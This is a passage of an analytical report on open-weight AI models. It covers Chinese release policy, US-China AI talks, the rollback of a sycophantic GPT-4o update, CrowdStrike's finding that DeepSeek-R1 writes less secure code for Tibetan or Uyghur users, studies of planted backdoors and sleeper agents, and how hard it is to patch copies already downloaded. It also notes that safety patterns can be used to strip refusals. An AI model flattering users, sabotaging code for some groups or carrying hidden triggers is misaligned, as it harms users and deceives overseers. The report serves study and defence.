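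Developers have also started changing their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive cyber abilities. Tencent removed some of these abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said in November that it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

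The timing suggests that pressure from Beijing affected what companies released, but no public order requires these changes. Companies also have their own reasons for making them. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be capable enough to do real harm. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, but it had done the same with an earlier one, which Webster attributes mainly to its cloud business.

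### Why Beijing wants open models

Open release helps China make up for its shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. The government also wants banks, government departments and the military to have AI that no supplier can cut off. A closed Chinese model would keep their data in the country, but these institutions would still depend on its developer to run the service. With the weights, they can run a model offline and fine-tune it on secret data.

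Beijing gains influence when other countries build on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, based a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whose work Cheung and Wang cite, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. This might be optimistic, since Singapore can fine-tune Qwen however it likes without copying Chinese law. But its engineers may get used to Chinese tools, and some users may go on to buy Chinese cloud services.

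Open models also put pressure on American companies' prices. Yoon argues in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* that exclusive access to a model is hard to sell when people can get an equally good one for free. Even if China earned little from its models, releasing them could make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for their next ones. Free models would also make it harder for Chinese developers to earn money, which is one reason some of them might choose to close their models without being ordered to.

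Chinese officials may think they risk little in return. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people don't have enough computing power to use the largest models in ways that threaten China's security, and that the United States already has stronger models. This argument is less convincing when applied to criminals, who can rent servers or use a quantised copy that needs less computing power, and who may need only a few successful attacks to make money.

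### Why Beijing might limit them

In a speech at the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping called for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of political dissent would lead it to stop open releases, because a dissident with a powerful model would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write.

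Cyberattacks seem a more likely reason. Criminals or hostile governments could use a Chinese model against Chinese companies, and a major attack elsewhere could damage China's reputation. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. If someone used a Chinese model to help make a biological weapon, the political reaction would probably be much stronger than to a cyberattack.

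Beijing could respond to either danger without ending open release, by making developers leave certain information out of the training data or by requiring stronger refusals. It may also feel it has time to decide. Chinese models are several months behind American ones, so officials can reasonably expect new dangers to appear in the United States first. Waiting is sensible as long as officials get some warning, but it would help little if an American company kept a problem secret, or if a published Chinese model already had the dangerous ability and nobody had noticed.

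The Chinese government might become stricter if its AI developers succeed. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that China's leaders have tended to promote growth when they feel technologically behind and assert control when they feel strong. The October proposal fits this pattern, since it came after a summer in which Chinese models had gained on American ones. But the paper also notes that China's economy is weak, which gives leaders a reason to avoid rules that would hurt a successful industry.

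### International talks and promises

In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

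Foreign governments want Moonshot to test its models before release, but exchanging testing methods doesn't oblige either country to use them. The announcements contained no specific commitment on open weights and no provision for inspections. The White House also did not specify which incidents would justify using the warning channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site.

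Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). This could work when a developer's own agents break into a website, because the developer has records of what they did. It would work less well for open-weight models. If a gang in a third country used its own copy of Kimi K3 to shut down a hospital in Texas, Moonshot, the model's developer, might learn about it from the news. Beijing could still help investigate the model, but it would have had nothing to report in advance.

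China's own international project is more concerned with spreading AI. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and aims to help developing countries catch up. The Commerce Ministry has promised to ease exports of controlled technology for cooperation between members. Members can therefore expect open-weight models among the benefits. The announced aims give the organisation no power to stop a dangerous release or check how a developer tested its model.

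Some Chinese developers have made safety promises of their own. Zhipu was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. The signatories promised to assess severe risks and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below limits they had set. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made separate safety commitments through a national industry alliance.

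The Seoul promises make no exception for open-weight models, so they should apply to a release like GLM-5.2. But they are voluntary, each company sets its own limits, and no outside inspector checks whether it follows them. Researchers can test published weights for dangerous abilities, but they can't tell from the weights whether the company ran the same tests before release, or what it would have done if the results had been worse.

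### Whether both countries would hold back

Suppose a Chinese developer finishes a model that could help a small group create a dangerous virus. An outbreak could kill people in Shanghai as well as Chicago, so the Chinese government would have a strong reason to keep the weights private even if the United States promised nothing in return. The American government would have the same reason to stop an American developer from releasing such a model, so neither government would need to trust the other.

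Cyberattacks are a harder case because the damage may fall mostly on other countries. China would gain influence and publicity from releasing a model, while many of the victims might be American or European. Beijing's proposed ban on exporting some attack tools suggests that it sees a danger to itself too, although the ban wouldn't stop companies from publishing most capable models.

China also gains more from releasing a model when American companies keep theirs closed. A developer in Brazil who wants to run one of the strongest models on her own servers then has few alternatives to a Chinese one. American politicians who dislike depending on Chinese models have a reason to encourage more open releases at home, because equally good American models would shrink China's advantage. Both countries could then end up publishing models that both would prefer nobody had.

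Withholding a model is also less useful if someone else is about to publish an equivalent one. If the US government keeps an American model private but expects a Chinese company to release something similar in six months, it gains six months to prepare. That may be worthwhile, since companies can use the time to fix weaknesses found with the model. If an equivalent is already available, withholding another model does little for security, and the developer loses customers.

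An agreement between the two countries could make each more confident that the other will hold back. It would probably have to be as narrow as the cooperation MacCarthy proposes, because China gains too much from ordinary open models to give them up. France and other countries with capable developers would eventually have to join.

Such an agreement would be easier to check than most arms control in at least one respect, because a company can't hide a public release of weights the way a country can hide a military programme. It would be harder to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Before release, only the developer and anyone it lets in can test the model, so each government would have to trust the other's tests or let foreign experts take part. Anyone can test the model after publication, but by then it is too late to keep it private.

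## How a flaw in a model is reported and repaired

Repairing a model takes roughly the same steps whether or not its weights are public. Someone reports bad behaviour, and the developer reproduces it, chooses a remedy, checks that the remedy hasn't damaged anything else and releases the result. The developer of a closed model can put off most of this work by restoring an earlier version on its servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

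### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

OpenAI started releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored use and feedback over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had it by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

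OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake. The company updates a model by training it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The faulty update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the influence of the score that had limited flattery.

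OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the model. It later said it was adding one.

The episode lasted five days, and OpenAI could end it without first understanding the flaw. It published its explanation on 2 May, after users had the old version back. It also had little need to test that version for side effects, because millions of people had been using it the week before. Restoring an old version gives the developer time to make a better one.

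### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In 2025, CrowdStrike found a flaw that harms users in the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether the model wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The researchers ran the published weights themselves so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API couldn't affect the results.

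They wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. They then added phrases to the system prompt, irrelevant to the tasks, about who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. With 121 variations on each task and five attempts at each prompt, each model they tested produced 30,250 answers. A second language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

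R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In one example, R1 wrote sound code for processing payments, but when the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code and made errors that would have stopped the program from running. In a later test, it built a website for Uyghurs that left the administrators' page and users' data open to anyone. It made less serious mistakes on a website for football fans.

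The Tibet figure isn't very strong evidence by itself. Each variation produced 250 answers, so 27.2% would be 68 vulnerable ones, compared with about 48 without an added phrase. A difference that large could easily appear by chance somewhere among 121 variations. The similar results for several sensitive subjects are more convincing. A human checked 85 answers and found that the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its errors shouldn't matter much if they were equally common for every phrase, but it may have been more likely to label code vulnerable when words like "Falun Gong" appeared. CrowdStrike gives no figures for how the same phrases affected Western models' code.

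CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate some groups with bad things, which then affected the code it wrote. If so, DeepSeek would have to weaken that association while keeping R1 compliant with the rules.

DeepSeek does not seem to have responded publicly. The Washington Post reported CrowdStrike's first results in September 2025 and asked DeepSeek for comment, but had received no answer when Tom's Hardware covered the story in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. CrowdStrike's fuller account in November mentions neither a private report to DeepSeek nor a reply. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, recorded the finding in its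 AI incidents monitor as *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), but the entry doesn't oblige anyone to fix the model.

Open weights made the flaw easier to find and reproduce, but it still had to be corrected. CrowdStrike could test R1 without DeepSeek's permission, and another researcher can try to reproduce the result on exactly the same weights years later. Outsiders usually can't do that with a closed model once its developer has changed it.

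### Why a model patch is not like a software patch

If a website lets anyone open its administrators' page without a password, a programmer can look for the code that should require one. She adds the missing check, a colleague reviews the change, and they test the page again. They can then show that they have fixed this mistake, though they may not have proved that the website is secure.

People write ordinary software as explicit instructions, whereas AI systems use probabilistic rules learned from data (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). R1's tendency to write insecure code for Tibetans comes from weights among its 671 billion parameters rather than from an explicit instruction. The same weights also help it write secure code for a football club and answer questions about Tibetan history.

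Suppose DeepSeek trained R1 further on examples of secure code for Tibetan organisations. Each training step would change many weights slightly, making R1 more likely to write secure code in similar cases. R1 might then write vulnerable code for Tibet 19% of the time instead of 27%, but still write worse code for Uyghurs because the examples didn't mention them. It might also become worse at another programming language or start refusing harmless requests. DeepSeek would therefore have to test abilities that seem unrelated to the flaw, because a change that looks helpful can cause other problems, as OpenAI's new score for user ratings did.

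Testing cannot cover every prompt. If a tester gets 30,250 answers without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of answers.) At that rate, someone who asks for a million pieces of code could still get about 100 bad ones. This limit applies only if users' prompts resemble the ones in the test, and a flaw triggered by particular words may not appear until somebody uses them.

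R1 writes vulnerable code fairly often anyway, so a more realistic aim is for prompts that mention Tibet to produce it no more often than other prompts do. This is also hard to confirm. A rate of 19% measured from 250 answers has a margin of error of about five percentage points. A tester would need about 3,000 answers with Tibet in the prompt and 3,000 without it to measure the difference to within two points.

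### The choice of remedies

DeepSeek, or a company using R1, could try to deal with the insecure code in several ways.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt or prompt template | A few hours' work and some testing | Every copy that uses the new wording; the weights stay the same |
| Add a filter outside the model | Extra computing for each answer, and false alarms | Each product that includes the filter |
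| Train the model further | Good examples, powerful hardware and broad testing | Anyone who installs the new weights |
| Edit the weights or make the model unlearn something | Research to find the right change, and broad testing | Anyone who installs the new weights |
| Train a new model | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | Anyone who switches to it |

Changing the prompt is usually the quickest fix, and it was OpenAI's first step on that Sunday night. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the prompts on other people's servers, but it can publish better instructions or correct the prompt template, a file that arranges instructions and messages in the form the model expects. With R1, a company in Tibet could leave its location out of the system prompt. CrowdStrike put its phrases only in the system prompt, so its results don't show whether mentioning Tibet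 in the company's documents would have the same effect.

A filter outside the model can check code written by R1 before anyone uses it. Users can switch the filter off, but a company worried about insecure code has no reason to. UK AISI thinks filters help prevent accidental harm and that companies can build them into their products. But an automatic scanner that detects a password written into the code may miss an administrators' page that doesn't require one, so a programmer would still have to review important code.

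Further training changes the model itself. DeepSeek could train R1 on examples of secure code for the affected groups, or reward it for writing equally secure code for everyone. The company might not need to know the cause of the flaw, but it would need a reliable test of whether the training had worked. Another company with the weights could do the same if it could afford the hardware to train such a large model.

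Editing and unlearning aim for a narrower change. In editing, researchers look for the weights that matter most for a fact or behaviour and change them directly. Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge or abilities. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge a model has already acquired is hard to remove or substantially change. R1's flaw may be even harder to fix, because a useful model should know about both Tibet and programming, so researchers would have to remove only the harmful connection between them.

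A developer that trains a new model can also change the original training data, which gives it the best chance of removing the cause of the flaw. But the new model may have other flaws, so the developer must start testing again. DeepSeek would also have to replace more than one model. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version that DeepSeek had made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers, and found that this version often showed even stronger bias than R1. Repairing R1 would not fix the smaller model, so somebody would have to retrain that too.

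### Removing a planted backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the model receives a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. R1's insecure code resembles a backdoor because it depends on certain words, but nobody has shown that anyone planted it. Governments that distrust a foreign developer have reason to worry that it might plant a backdoor. Users can try to remove one by training their own copies of the weights, but experiments with this have had mixed results.

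In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), researchers planted backdoors in language models and then trained the models further on ordinary web text. As few as 500 steps of this further training removed the backdoors, no matter how long the attacker had spent training them in. The models' original training took 400,000 steps.

A later experiment, in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), used a backdoor that made a model respond to a trigger by inserting a particular secret key into the code it wrote. An attacker who knows the key may be able to break into any program that uses it. The researchers then trained the model on harmless programming examples, and the backdoor disappeared even when none of the examples corrected the model's response to the trigger.

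These results appear to conflict with a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that later safety training didn't fully remove backdoors. The results may differ because the secret-key backdoor was unlike the programming examples that removed it, whereas the backdoors in Hubinger's study were closer to the material in the safety training.

The experiments also measured different things. The secret-key researchers counted only exact copies of the key, so a model that got one character wrong would have passed. Hubinger and colleagues looked for a short hostile phrase or for vulnerable code in general. The tendency to write vulnerable code is probably harder to remove than one exact string, because a model can write such code in thousands of ways. R1's flaw is much more like that tendency than like an exact string.

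These researchers all planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which triggers to test. A bank that fine-tunes a foreign model on its own documents might remove a backdoor without knowing it was there. But a bank that suspects a backdoor and doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that fine-tuning removed it.

### Flaws in the surrounding software

Flaws in vLLM and Ollama, two programs that people use to run open-weight models, are much easier to deal with than flaws in the models themselves, because the maintainers can release an ordinary software update. They can also get an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and a description. Companies can use these entries to check whether they are running a faulty version. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describes the programme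 as voluntary and international.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites two 2025 vulnerability entries, CVE-2025-1550 and CVE-2025-8747, related to Keras, a widely used machine learning library. Users can protect themselves from commands hidden in a model file by converting it to a safer format, which doesn't change what the model has learned.

### Whether the CVE catalogue accepts flaws in weights

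Nvidia argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that most flaws in weights don't belong in the CVE catalogue. The CVE Program's policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Nvidia would therefore ask whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks such a guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to one model, so that an entry would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. For example, any model may respond badly to hostile text.

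Nvidia compares this with an attack on a database through a badly written website. The database answers a malicious query as it should, and the fault lies with the website for letting the query through. Similarly, a company that lets an AI model read strangers' emails should limit what the model can do afterwards. Nvidia accepts one possible exception, for a backdoor that someone plants through the training data, because it is a specific defect in a specific set of weights.

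The insecure code that R1 writes doesn't fit easily into either category. The problem seems to be specific to R1 and its derivatives, so an entry might help companies find copies and take precautions. But R1 only makes other programs less secure, and only some of the time. It doesn't leak data or let attackers into the computer it runs on. If CrowdStrike is right that DeepSeek didn't intend the problem, it isn't a planted backdoor either. A strict reading of Nvidia's criteria would probably exclude it, even though it could harm a user as much as a flaw in vLLM could.

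Nvidia has an interest here because it publishes its own models and would presumably rather not have CVE entries for them. But people who run the catalogue share part of its view. In October 2025 a CVE working group on AI presented a draft guide to the programme's board and emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in models (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The draft covered prompt injection, in which hostile text takes control of a model, and bugs in loading model files.

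The rules for reporting flaws in AI models remain unsettled. The security company Palo Alto Networks argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* that vulnerability sharing should expand to cover attacks such as poisoned training data, which it considers outside the CVE catalogue's present scope. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants at a July 2026 AI conference found gaps in how the programme identifies products and assigns numbers, but didn't reach a clear consensus on how far to change it.

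The separate AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) does accept flaws in models, but it had only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The CVE catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025 alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). A company that relies on security software to learn of flaws is therefore much more likely to hear about a bug in Keras than about R1's bias.

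### Where a researcher can send a report

A developer may be willing to fix a flaw that never gets a CVE number, but many AI companies don't provide a clear way to report one. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no reporting channel. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Many of the companies that did address AI flaws accepted reports of prompt injection but excluded false answers or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

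Which reporting channels Chinese developers offer is less clear. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Four belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the others to security organisations and incident databases, and none to a Chinese developer. Because the researchers chose prominent systems, this doesn't show that Chinese companies have no channels, but it suggests that a Western researcher may have trouble finding them.

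She could post the flaw on the model's public Hugging Face page, where other users might see it. This is reasonable if the flaw makes the model write insecure code, because users can start reviewing their programs, but it is riskier if the flaw helps people misuse the model. Security researchers normally tell a developer privately and wait for a repair before publishing the details. Waiting would still give possible victims time to prepare, but publishing after the repair would be less safe than with a closed model, because criminals can keep their old copies.

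Different developers' models can also have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on Kimi, Qwen and GPT may have to contact all three developers. OpenAI's form for reporting security flaws has seven fields, while one run by MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains the CVE catalogue, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, which might matter to an employee who finds a flaw in her own company's model.

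In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed changing this system by adding a standard form for reports, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a shared way to send reports to every company a flaw might affect, as coordinators already do for some software flaws. Legal protection matters less to someone who tests a downloaded model on her own computer than to someone who attacks a company's live service, but she would benefit just as much from knowing where to send the result.

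FLARE-AI is an attempt to build a form for reporting flaws and a way to share the reports. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to submit even as evidence. Reporters must fill in only six fields but can complete up to 30. The system then suggests recipients and can send the same report to several developers, government agencies and databases. It doesn't keep a copy, partly because a central collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

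If CrowdStrike had used such a system for R1, both DeepSeek and Hugging Face could have received the report. Hugging Face couldn't have repaired everyone's copies, but it could have put a warning on R1's page even if DeepSeek never replied. Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI, and some organisations have agreed to receive FLARE-AI reports.

So far the evidence for FLARE-AI comes mostly from consultations with 49 experts and tests of early versions, in which security researchers reported real flaws they had found. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and no Chinese developers. They also defer work on flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning, which is how many flaws in open-weight models are likely to spread.

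## Why a fix or a recall does not reach the copies in use

Suppose Moonshot learned that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model it released in early 2026, sometimes writes insecure code. It could train a corrected version, test it and upload the new weights to Hugging Face for anyone to download. But this wouldn't change the copies people had already downloaded or the products companies had built on them, and Moonshot wouldn't know where most of these were.

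### From the developer's page to a finished product

The old weights would be in many places, and in each of them somebody would have to replace them.

| Where the old weights are | Who must act | What it costs | Whether they would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's page and its own service | The developer | Making and testing the fix | Yes |
| Mirrors and companies' internal stores | Whoever runs the mirror or store | A download of up to hundreds of gigabytes | Only if they check the original page or copy it automatically |
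| Quantised copies | Whoever made the copy, often a volunteer | Hours of computing and a new round of tests | Only if they still follow the developer |
| Derivatives | Whoever made the derivative | Repeating the fine-tuning and the tests | Only if they recorded which version they started from and still follow it |
| Inference providers | The provider | Loading and testing the new weights | Usually, because they watch for releases |
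| Finished products | The company that sells the product | Testing the whole product, and sometimes months of rebuilding | Only if it knows which model the product contains |

How Moonshot published the fix would affect who received it. Many programs load a model from Hugging Face by name and check for newer files when they start. If Moonshot replaced the files under the old name, these programs would switch to the corrected version when they next restarted. But the switch could change how a working product behaves without warning, so careful companies set their software to keep one exact version. Developers also often publish a revised model under a new name, as DeepSeek did with R1-0528 in May 2025, and users then have to change their settings to get it. Ollama keeps the copy it has until the user downloads another.

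Rounding can also erase a small correction when a model is quantised. If the fix changes a weight by less than the gap between two values that the lower precision allows, the new quantised copy may store the same number as the old one. Anyone who quantises the corrected model therefore has to test for the flaw again rather than rely on Moonshot's tests of the full version.

Inference providers are the easiest to reach. They are few compared with private users, they compete to offer new models, and one change on a provider's servers reaches all its customers. Some customers will still want the old version because they have adjusted their prompts to it and don't want to retest everything. A provider may offer both versions to keep those customers.

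Moonshot would have no good way to tell everyone else. People can download most models without giving a name. Some developers ask for an email address first and could write to those people, but not to anyone who got the weights from a mirror or a colleague. Security software that checks for known flaws wouldn't help much either, since flaws in weights rarely get an entry in the CVE catalogue.

### Why derivatives inherit flaws

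A derivative is usually a complete file of weights that no longer depends on the original page, so it does not change when the developer corrects the original. Some fine-tuners publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that a program adds to the original weights when it loads them. A user could try adding the adapter to the corrected weights, but would have to check that the combination still worked.

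Fine-tuning a model for legal drafting may not remove flaws unrelated to law. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote jailbreaks for several original models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. They concluded that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from the originals. A derivative may therefore have a flaw that its maker didn't cause and has never tested for.

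Unsafe files can pass to derivatives in the same way. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed a small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. A security scanner had flagged it because its file could run commands on the computer that loaded it. People had made 24 derivatives, and only four used a safer file format. Several of the other 20 triggered warnings, and the scanner hadn't checked most of them. Converting a file to the safer format is much easier than correcting a model's behaviour, so the low number suggests that many makers of derivatives do little maintenance after publishing.

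To rebuild a derivative properly, its maker has to fine-tune the corrected model on the same examples. She may have lost the examples or be unable to afford the computing time again. If the fine-tuning made the model less safe, she may also need to repeat some of the original developer's safety training. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a cheaper way to restore safety, describes repeating all of that training for every customised model as prohibitively expensive.

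### Carrying a fix over as a difference

Researchers have tried to avoid this cost with arithmetic on the weights. Write W for the original weights, W′ for the corrected ones and D for the derivative. The maker of the derivative can work out what her fine-tuning changed, which is D − W, and add it to the corrected model:

new derivative = W′ + (D − W)

This equals D + (W′ − W), so she can also think of it as adding the developer's correction to her derivative. The calculation needs no training examples and very little computing, but the two versions must have the same structure, so that each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other.

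In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the changes that Meta's instruction training had made to version 3.0 of its eight-billion-parameter Llama model and added them to the untuned version 3.1. Its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 21.9% to 32.6%, slightly above the 31.3% of Meta's own instruction-trained version 3.1.

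On a harder mathematics test, the combined model scored 29.9%, far below the 50.3% of Meta's version 3.1 and close to the 28.8% of the old instruction-trained version 3.0. Meta had apparently improved its instruction training between the two versions, and the combined model got the old training. A flaw from the old training could return in the same way.

The method had mixed results for languages. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned version 3.0 on Turkish and moved the changes to version 3.1, whose score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%. The same procedure did not help with Sinhala, because Meta's version 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than their fine-tuned version 3.0.

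Fine-tuning changes are more likely to transfer well when the two versions of a model are close. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues used copies of one model that its developer had saved at different points in its training. The final copy scored 65.5% on school mathematics problems. Adding the fine-tuning changes from a copy saved shortly before raised this to 77.1%, but adding those from a much earlier copy reduced it to 19.6%. A correction made by a short period of extra training should leave the new weights close to the old ones, which makes a successful transfer more likely. Moving a derivative of Kimi K2.5 to the much larger Kimi K3 would be much harder, and adding the changes directly wouldn't work if the two models had different structures.

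These experiments measured general abilities, so they don't show whether a fix for a particular flaw would carry over to the derivative. The derivative's maker would still have to test for the flaw. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which proposes another way to move fine-tuning between versions, also warns that people must monitor and validate the results.

### One patch for many derivatives

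A developer could instead publish one small patch for all the derivatives of a model. Han and Takahashi (2026) tested this in *Safety Direction Adapter* on models people had published on Hugging Face. They gave the original model harmful and harmless prompts and looked for a pattern in its internal calculations that distinguished the two. They then turned the pattern into a small file of weight changes. A user can add the file to any derivative of that model without further training, and remove it if it causes problems.

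The main test covered eight relatives of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Han and Takahashi scored each on refusing harmful requests, refusing help with cyberattacks, answering harmless questions that sound harmful, and general knowledge. Before the patch, the average of the four scores was 4.2 points below that of Meta's instruction-trained model. The patch recovered about 2.3 of those points. Most of the improvement came from refusals of harmful requests, where the patched models did better than Meta's. On a second group, based on Alibaba's Qwen3, the patch recovered only 36% of the lost points, and better refusals came with larger drops in the other scores.

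The Llama average includes the raw model from which Meta made its instruction-trained one. The raw model isn't really a derivative, and it did worst. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.2 points to about 2.6, and two of the remaining seven models scored better overall than Meta's instruction-trained model. So fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe, and a patch that makes every derivative refuse more may be unnecessary for some of them.

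These models are far smaller than Kimi K2.5, although Han and Takahashi also tried some with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. They don't claim the patch would stop a deliberate attack on the model, and they warn that publishing such a patch could help attackers, since researchers have used the same kind of pattern to remove refusals.

*LSSF* (2026) describes another way to find a suitable change. It fine-tunes a safe model until the model complies with harmful requests, records how the weights changed and uses the reverse of that change to repair unsafe derivatives. According to the paper, removing safeguards takes far less training than creating them. All of these methods still depend on the person who holds the derivative to find the patch, install it and test the result.

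### How often people replace their models

Software developers seem to replace models less often than other components. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. Developers mostly added models for new features and kept the old ones. This doesn't prove that they ignore fixes, because there may have been few to install. But a project that accumulates models has more of them to check when somebody reports a flaw.

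A public warning often isn't enough to keep a flagged model out of use. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, mostly for unsafe files or hidden commands. They found 3,757 of them, across more than 5,000 projects. The warnings were on Hugging Face, while the code that loaded the models was on GitHub. In the code patterns they analysed, they found no sign that developers had checked where a model came from or cleaned its file before loading it. Some developers had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

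Some of these numbers make the danger look greater than it is. The most common flagged model was one Hugging Face made for automated tests, and an old project on GitHub may have no users. But the count couldn't include private code, where most companies keep their products.

Old models also remain on servers that nobody seems to maintain. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that strangers could reach about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries over the internet. Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were among the most common model families, although Alibaba and Google had already released Qwen3 and Gemma 3. An old model isn't necessarily faulty, and it may suit a cheap computer better than a new one. But an owner who hasn't closed a server to strangers probably isn't checking for corrected weights.

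Developers of closed models, unlike those of open-weight models, can force people to stop using an old version by shutting it down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source applications moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had shut down. He estimates that 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, when requests to the old model would normally fail, and half came more than 39 days after it. Longer notice helped. Only about 13% of changes came late when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had about two to four months' notice.

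Many of these applications were probably hobby projects, and some developers changed the code without reporting that anything had broken. Even so, developers often did not act in time when a deadline threatened to break their applications. Someone with a downloaded copy of a model has no such deadline, because the copy keeps working.

Kim also measured how much code the developers had to change. Applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of six new lines, but those that used a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 62 applications. The difference makes sense, though, because a company that changes the underlying model loses its fine-tuning and must repeat it.

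### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor told Congress

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report*, published on 20 November 2026, describes in unusual detail what happens to Chinese open-weight models inside large companies.

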